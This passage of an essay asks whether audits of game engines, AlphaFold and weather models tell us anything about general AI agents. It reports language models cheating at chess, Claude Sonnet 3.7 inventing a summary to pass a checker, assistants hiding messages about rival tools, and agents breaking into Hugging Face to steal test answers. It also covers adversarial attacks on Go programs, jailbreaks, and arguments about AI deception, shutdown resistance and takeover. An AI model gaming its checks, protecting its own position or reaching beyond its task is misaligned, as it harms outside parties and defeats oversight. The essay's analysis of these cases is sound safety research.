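### Keeping the older method running

Forecasters have been able to use the two approaches together. The National Hurricane Center tested the machine-learning models with its partners, then used them in 2025 as one source of guidance among several, according to the National Weather Service. Alet and colleagues found that a consensus forecast improved substantially when they added their model to it. Zhang and colleagues argue for continuing to fund and run both kinds of model.

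The 2022 heat records give a rough idea of what a second method adds. Of every 1,000 records, GraphCast missed 699 and HRES missed 469. A weather service that warned whenever either model forecast a record would miss at least 168 and at most 469, the same as HRES alone. If the two models' misses were unrelated, it would miss about 328. It would also issue between 990 and 1,288 false alarms. The actual number of misses depends on how often both models miss the same record. Adding a second machine-learning model to GraphCast would probably help less than adding HRES, because Zhang and colleagues found that machine-learning models tend to make errors on the same events.

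Some consensus forecasts give more weight to models that have been more accurate in the past, which can hide failures on extreme events. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the networks that failed on Category 5 storms matched the others on everyday weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms, so weights based on those cases would have been about the same for all of them. Category 5 storms are too rare to correct the weights quickly. The Atlantic had three in 2025, the second-highest number on record, and a model that misses one such storm in five would have a 51% chance of missing none of the three.

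When machine-learning and physics-based models disagree widely, forecasters can look more closely before the outcome is known, especially if the physics-based model predicts a stronger event than any in the machine-learning model's training data. But the two kinds of model are not completely independent. Most machine-learning models start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current weather, so an error in that estimate can cause errors in both forecasts. Researchers have begun to build models that start directly from observations, which would make the comparison more independent. Until weather services adopt such models, a service that shut down its physics-based system to save money would lose both the check on its machine-learning forecasts and the starting point for them.

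## Deciding what carries over to general AI agents

The audits of Leela, KataGo, AlphaFold and the weather models each produced findings about one system in one field. A company that wants to let an AI agent run its computers needs to know which of those findings apply to the agent. A general AI agent here means a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through a task in many steps. It differs from a chess engine in so many ways that each finding has to be judged separately.

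### Judging one finding

1. Name the mechanism. "KataGo misjudges loops of stones" describes a symptom. A mechanism is a cause that could also operate in a system that has never seen a Go board.
2. List the rival causes that fit the same evidence, and rule some out by changing one thing at a time.
3. Ask whether general agents share the causes that remain.
4. Find or build a case that could prove the answer wrong, and write down the prediction before looking at the result.
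5. Carry over only what survives, along with its conditions.

David Wu suspected that the loop flaw came from KataGo's convolutional design, which passes information between neighbouring points and may therefore learn a rule for small groups that fails on large ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a transformer, which can relate any part of the board directly to any other. They estimated that the program matched top professionals at 32,768 visits per move. An adversarial policy still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a loop.

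The flaw therefore doesn't require convolution. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent who builds loops. They also leave open the possibility that the flaw is common to deep learning in general. If so, language models would probably have it too. If it comes from self-play, they would not necessarily have it, since they learn mainly from human text and then from tasks with checkable answers.

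A researcher could separate the two causes by training a third program only on human games and then training an adversary against it. If the adversary won 75% of 400 games, self-play would not be the main cause, whereas a 10% win rate would make self-play the likely cause. The program trained on human games would be weaker overall, but that should hardly matter, since the adversary's ordinary play is so poor that amateurs beat it. A high win rate would still be ambiguous, because large loops are rare in human games too and the program might fail for lack of examples.

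People can make almost any finding carry over, or none, by choosing how broadly to describe the mechanism. A useful description is narrower than "neural networks make mistakes", which applies to every agent but predicts nothing about any of them, and broader than "networks miscount the liberties of looped groups", which applies to no general agent. One example is "training on the situations that good play produces leaves errors in situations that an opponent can steer towards". This predicts that ordinary tests will overstate an agent's safety against attackers, and that training on known attacks will protect it less well against new variants. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models, which do not learn by self-play, also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them, which is some evidence for the broader description.

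### How engines and agents differ

| Feature | Chess or Go engine | General AI agent | Consequence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The rules define winning | People describe the task in words, with gaps | Engine tests can't show an agent meeting the wording and missing the intention |
| World | Legal moves on a board | Files, networks, other people's systems | Nobody can list all possible failures |
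| Training | Mostly self-play or engine games | Human text, then rewards for completed tasks | Some engine flaws won't appear in agents, and habits learned from people won't appear in engines |
| Explanation | A move and a number | Arguments in words, which may be false | Engines can't test methods that question the system |
| Awareness of testing | None | Sometimes voiced | Good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards |
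| Power outside the task | Practically none | Whatever its tools allow | Harm can come before anyone reviews the output |

AlphaFold and the weather models resemble the engines in most rows because they can only output a structure or a map. But they learned from measurements, which introduces different kinds of errors.

People disagree most about the first two rows. Omohundro (2008) predicted that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Chess engines have become much stronger since then and do none of this.

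Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) explains why we should not expect chess programs to develop such drives. A chess program searches a space of moves that its designers defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power can't lead it to strategies outside it. The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* adds that many different goals would look like "trying to win" if we saw only legal chess moves. An engine doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, and it doesn't seek out more games to win. Training never rewarded such behaviour, so its play on the board is no evidence about what it would pursue elsewhere.

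A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied to the post that chess engines do pursue goals but are safe because they can do so little. A position offers a few dozen legal moves, so a person could list them all in advance and confirm that none is dangerous. The post's author answered that the number of outputs matters less than how narrowly the engines are trained.

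These explanations predict different things about agents. If an engine is safe because it has a small set of possible actions, that safety disappears once a system gets tools. If it is safe because its training was narrow, an agent with tools but narrow training might stay safe. A case where a system plays chess and can also do other things would help decide between the explanations, and researchers produced such a case in 2025.

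### Language models that cheated at chess

Palisade Research, a group that studies how AI systems misbehave, had several language models play against Stockfish, which is much stronger at chess than they are. According to *Sore loser*, a Fortune report (Morris, 2025), some of them cheated, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which turned to Stockfish itself for help.

The models played the same game as Leela, with the same definition of winning, so the misbehaviour came from the player and its surroundings. But unlike Leela, the models had broad training and could do more than choose a move, so we can't tell from this case whether the MIRI employee or the post's author was right. A language model that can only submit legal moves can't tamper with anything, so we would need to test a network trained only on chess in an environment where some actions change the game file. If it learned to use those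 actions whenever they led to a win, broad training would not be necessary for cheating.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess study as a single toy setting and adds eight other settings, five of which involve no coding. Specification gaming means scoring well by doing something the developers or users did not intend. In one setting, a model has to summarise articles, but one of the article files is empty. The model knows that a program will check only whether every answer is present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

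Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Telling a model not to use a particular trick, or giving it a way to say that it couldn't do the task, reduced the rate a lot but not to zero. The models date from 2025, so these rates may not describe current ones. The comparison of related models is more likely to still apply. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier versions could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

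Two of the settings work like consistency checks, which shows that this method can carry over from engines to agents. An AI email assistant decides whether its user should read each message. In one version, a colleague recommends a better email assistant, and in the other, a better assistant for the chat program Slack. A model that serves its user should treat both messages alike. If it hides the first in 30% of trials and the second in 8%, the 22-point gap is evidence that it protects its own position, even if nobody knows how often hiding such a message would be right.

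The scoring has a small flaw because it counts negative gaps as zero. If an unbiased model hides both messages 10% of the time and the researcher runs 100 trials of each, chance alone would produce an average score of about 1.7 points. An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour should report the negative gaps as well.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents acted on their own to steal the test's solutions. Anthropic has reported similar cases, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens more across the major companies.

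In the chess study, the invented summary and the break-in, people set a task and a way of scoring it, and the system raised its score, or tried to, by a method they had not meant to allow. In the chess study and the break-in, this involved acting on something outside the task. Such a failure can happen only if the score depends on things the system can reach, such as a file, a program or another organisation's computer, and the system can take actions nobody listed in advance.

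No board game meets these conditions, because the rules alone determine who won, and the engine can only propose moves, which the rules accept or reject. A longer search or a cleverer adversary would not reveal this failure in Leela or KataGo. A possible exception is side effects on the computer running the engine. An engine that fills the memory might cause the operating system to shut down other programs, which would free more memory for the search, and training could in principle reward that by accident. But this would depend on how that computer was set up, and a memory limit would prevent it.

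These incidents also undermine the main test design in this field, which holds back the answers. When testing an engine, the danger is that the answers leak into the checking method, but an agent may fetch them itself. An agent that steals the answers gets a perfect score, so the worst behaviour would get the best result under the usual count of errors. An auditor has to record what the agent did as well as what it answered, and keep the answers somewhere the agent can't reach even if it breaks its restrictions.

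METR wants companies to log these incidents, have independent researchers investigate the serious ones, and find out how the motives behind them arose from training and deployment. This would apply the first step of the procedure above directly to agents. We know that these failures happen, but until someone does this work, we won't know which changes in training would make them rarer.

### If a method fails in Go

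Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI and worked on the attacks on KataGo, drew a broad conclusion from them in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in 2024. If researchers can't fix such flaws in a domain as simple as Go, he said, there is little near-term prospect of fixing similar ones in chatbots, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

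1. Serious attempts to protect Go programs from adversarial policies have failed.
2. Go is easier to protect than the fields in which general AI works.
3. A defence that fails in an easier field will fail in a harder one.

It follows that the same defences will fail for general AI.

The first premise is mostly true. Besides the transformer, Tseng and colleagues studied KataGo networks trained on hand-picked loop positions, and a network trained over nine rounds, in each of which an adversary found an attack and the network learned to resist it. With 65,536 visits per move, new adversaries beat the kind trained on loop positions in 56% of games and the nine-round network in 42%. Training the adversary that beat the nine-round network took 26% as much computing as had gone into the network.

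But the defences did make attacks harder. Scientific American reports that an adversary beat the nine-round network 81% of the time. That figure is for 512 visits per move, and at 4,096 visits the same adversary won 4% of the time. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any particular attack that stays the same. The defences didn't stop new attacks, but for many practical purposes what matters is how much effort a new attack takes.

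Tseng and colleagues give several reasons for the second premise. Go programs, unlike many other systems that have been attacked, are far above human level on average. An attacker can only place stones on legal points. In Go, playing well on average doesn't conflict with resisting attacks, since a perfect player would do both. The loop attack is also simple enough that people can explain to a novice how to avoid it.

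A Go program is also harder to defend than a general AI agent in some ways. KataGo must answer every move, whereas a chatbot can refuse a suspicious request or hand it to a person. The attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo that they could query as often as they liked. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for someone sending thousands of strange requests, close the account and change the model the next day. A Go program trained by self-play has also never learned the human concept of a loop, while a language model has read many explanations of human concepts, though it may use them badly.

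So the second premise is false if "easier" means easier in every respect that matters. The argument still mostly holds for systems in the same situation as KataGo, such as open-weight models. Anyone can download one and attack a frozen copy in private for months, and no operator can see the attack or update the copy. Failures in Go are therefore better evidence about these models than about one that a company hosts and monitors.

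The third premise holds only if the defence works the same way in both fields and gets the same effort. KataGo's developer devoted at most a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games to loop positions. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a way of finding attacks with less computing might change the result. A large AI company could spend far more than either project did. The premise also fails for methods, such as asking the system why it did something, that depend on abilities Go programs lack.

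Others used the same results to draw more cautious conclusions that don't depend on the second premise. Stephen Casper of MIT called the results some of the strongest evidence that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois thought the most important lesson was that people don't fully understand the systems they build.

### If a method succeeds

The converse argument is that a method that works on a superhuman engine will also work on a superhuman agent. It holds only if agents give the method no new ways to fail, but the table of differences lists several. For example, an agent might argue persuasively for its mistakes. Even within one field, AlphaFold's well-calibrated scores stopped being informative when researchers altered the binding sites.

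Success counts for more when it contradicts a general claim. The tests for contradictions showed that amateurs with four simple rules can find errors in Leela's evaluations. This disproves the common view that a judge who can't match a system's performance can't find its errors. It doesn't show that amateurs can oversee an agent, but anyone who says they can't now needs a more specific reason.

Some successes also depend on conditions that can hold in other fields. Scoring weather forecasts against later observations works because the model can't influence the weather. The same test should work for an agent that forecasts elections or company profits, as long as it has no power over the outcome. If it also trades shares or writes news articles, that condition no longer holds.

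### How much weight each result deserves

We usually learn more from a failure in an easy field than from a success. Suppose we think some method of oversight has a 30% chance of working on general agents (an invented figure), and we test it on a Go program. How far the result should change our estimate depends on how likely the method was to pass if it works on general agents, and how likely it was to pass if it doesn't.

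| Situation | Chance of passing in Go if it works on agents | Chance of passing in Go if it doesn't | Our estimate after a pass | Our estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go is easier in the ways that matter | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| The method needs explanations, which engines can't give | 50% | 40% | 35% | 26% |
| Go is a severe test that bad methods rarely pass | 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
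| The method breaks on agents only if they hide their errors | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |

In the first row, the probability that a method works on agents and passes in Go is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The probability that it doesn't work on agents but still passes is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A pass therefore raises the probability that the method works on agents from 30% to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.42), or 40%. A failure lowers it to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.28), or 5%. The failure changes the estimate by 25 points, compared with 10 for the pass.

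The asymmetry disappears in the second row, which covers cases like debate, and neither result there should change our minds much. In the third row, a success moves the estimate by 50 points and a failure by 28, so success is stronger evidence. A researcher who wants reassuring evidence should therefore design a test that a useless method would almost certainly fail, such as one with endgame positions where guessing, trusting the engine and copying another engine all score badly.

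The last row applies when the only danger is concealment. A pass then moves the estimate by one point, because an engine conceals nothing and the method would have passed whether or not it works against concealment.

### What optimists and pessimists make of this

Optimists point out that programs have reached superhuman strength without acquiring dangerous aims. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, concede that AlphaZero is more worrying than a pocket calculator because it needs no human help, its makers don't fully understand it, and training taught it to accept short-term losses for a later win. But they distinguish between short-term goals, whose results people can evaluate on their own merits, and long-term strategies, which people can judge only years later. They expect most of AI's usefulness to come from systems with short-term goals, and think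 people assisted by such systems could hold their own against an AI with long-term plans.

They also doubt that greater intelligence brings a decisive advantage in long-term planning, because real events become unpredictable after some time however clever the planner is. They cite army entrance tests taken by Swedish men. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had an average cognitive score of 6.7, below doctors at 7.4 and economists at 7, but earned more than either. This fits their view, but differences among people may be weak evidence about a system as far above people as Stockfish is at chess.

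Barak and Edelman's comparison with chess also affects how oversight should work. They contrast an AI adviser, which has to explain how its proposal would improve something people can measure, with an AI chief executive, whose strategy people must follow blindly. A queen sacrifice justified only by an enormous tree of replies is like an order from the chief executive. On this view, the expert panels that judged engine moves faced an unnecessarily hard version of the oversight problem, because a company can reject advice that comes without a reason it can check.

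The summer incidents weaken part of the optimistic case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a short-term task with a definite score, and they still harmed an outside company, so a limited goal doesn't keep an agent from using harmful means. The incidents don't refute Barak and Edelman, who accept that short-term systems can pose many risks but claim that a plan to take over the world isn't one of them.

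Pessimists reply that engines never had a reason to deceive anyone, so results on engines don't test their central worry. Nate Soares, a long-time leader of MIRI, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that deception isn't a separate trait that developers could find and remove. If deceiving people would serve an AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is generally good at using helpful facts will tend to use this one. In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, on the Cold Takes blog, Holden Karnofsky expects people to want assistants that find unexpected ways to achieve their assigned goals. Such assistants would aim at outcomes in the world much as a chess program aims at checkmate.

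*Can you offer more explanation for*, a comment about playing chess against a superintelligence that starts without its queen, illustrates the difference between a chess engine and a more general system. Stockfish can't edit the game file or take your wallet. A much more general system that had to win a hopeless position might do either, and nobody has a reliable way to restrict what it could do.

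Pessimists also warn that the flaws found by audits shouldn't reassure us. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes this argument using fortresses, a type of chess position that Stockfish misjudges even though it beats every human player. An AI with blind spots that any child would notice could also be dangerous. David Wu describes Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst case. That is compatible with the warning, since a person who can't steer a program towards its worst case will face its superhuman average play.

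The optimists are right that the checks found real errors in systems stronger than their judges, and the pessimists are right that none of those systems was trying to pass the checks. Both sides can accept every result in the earlier sections and still disagree about where concealment comes from. If Soares is right, concealment comes with general ability, and we can learn little about it by testing systems without that ability, as in the last row of the table. If concealment depends mainly on what developers reward, developers can study it now by training models in different ways and comparing them.

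The comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues is a start. Gaming increased with reinforcement learning in all four pairs, but so did ability. A better experiment would train two copies of one model to the same ability, one with a scorer it can trick and one with a scorer it can't, then give both copies tasks where hiding a failure would be to their advantage. If the second copy hid far fewer failures, that would be evidence against Soares's view at that level of ability. If both hid failures equally often, better scoring during training would not be enough.
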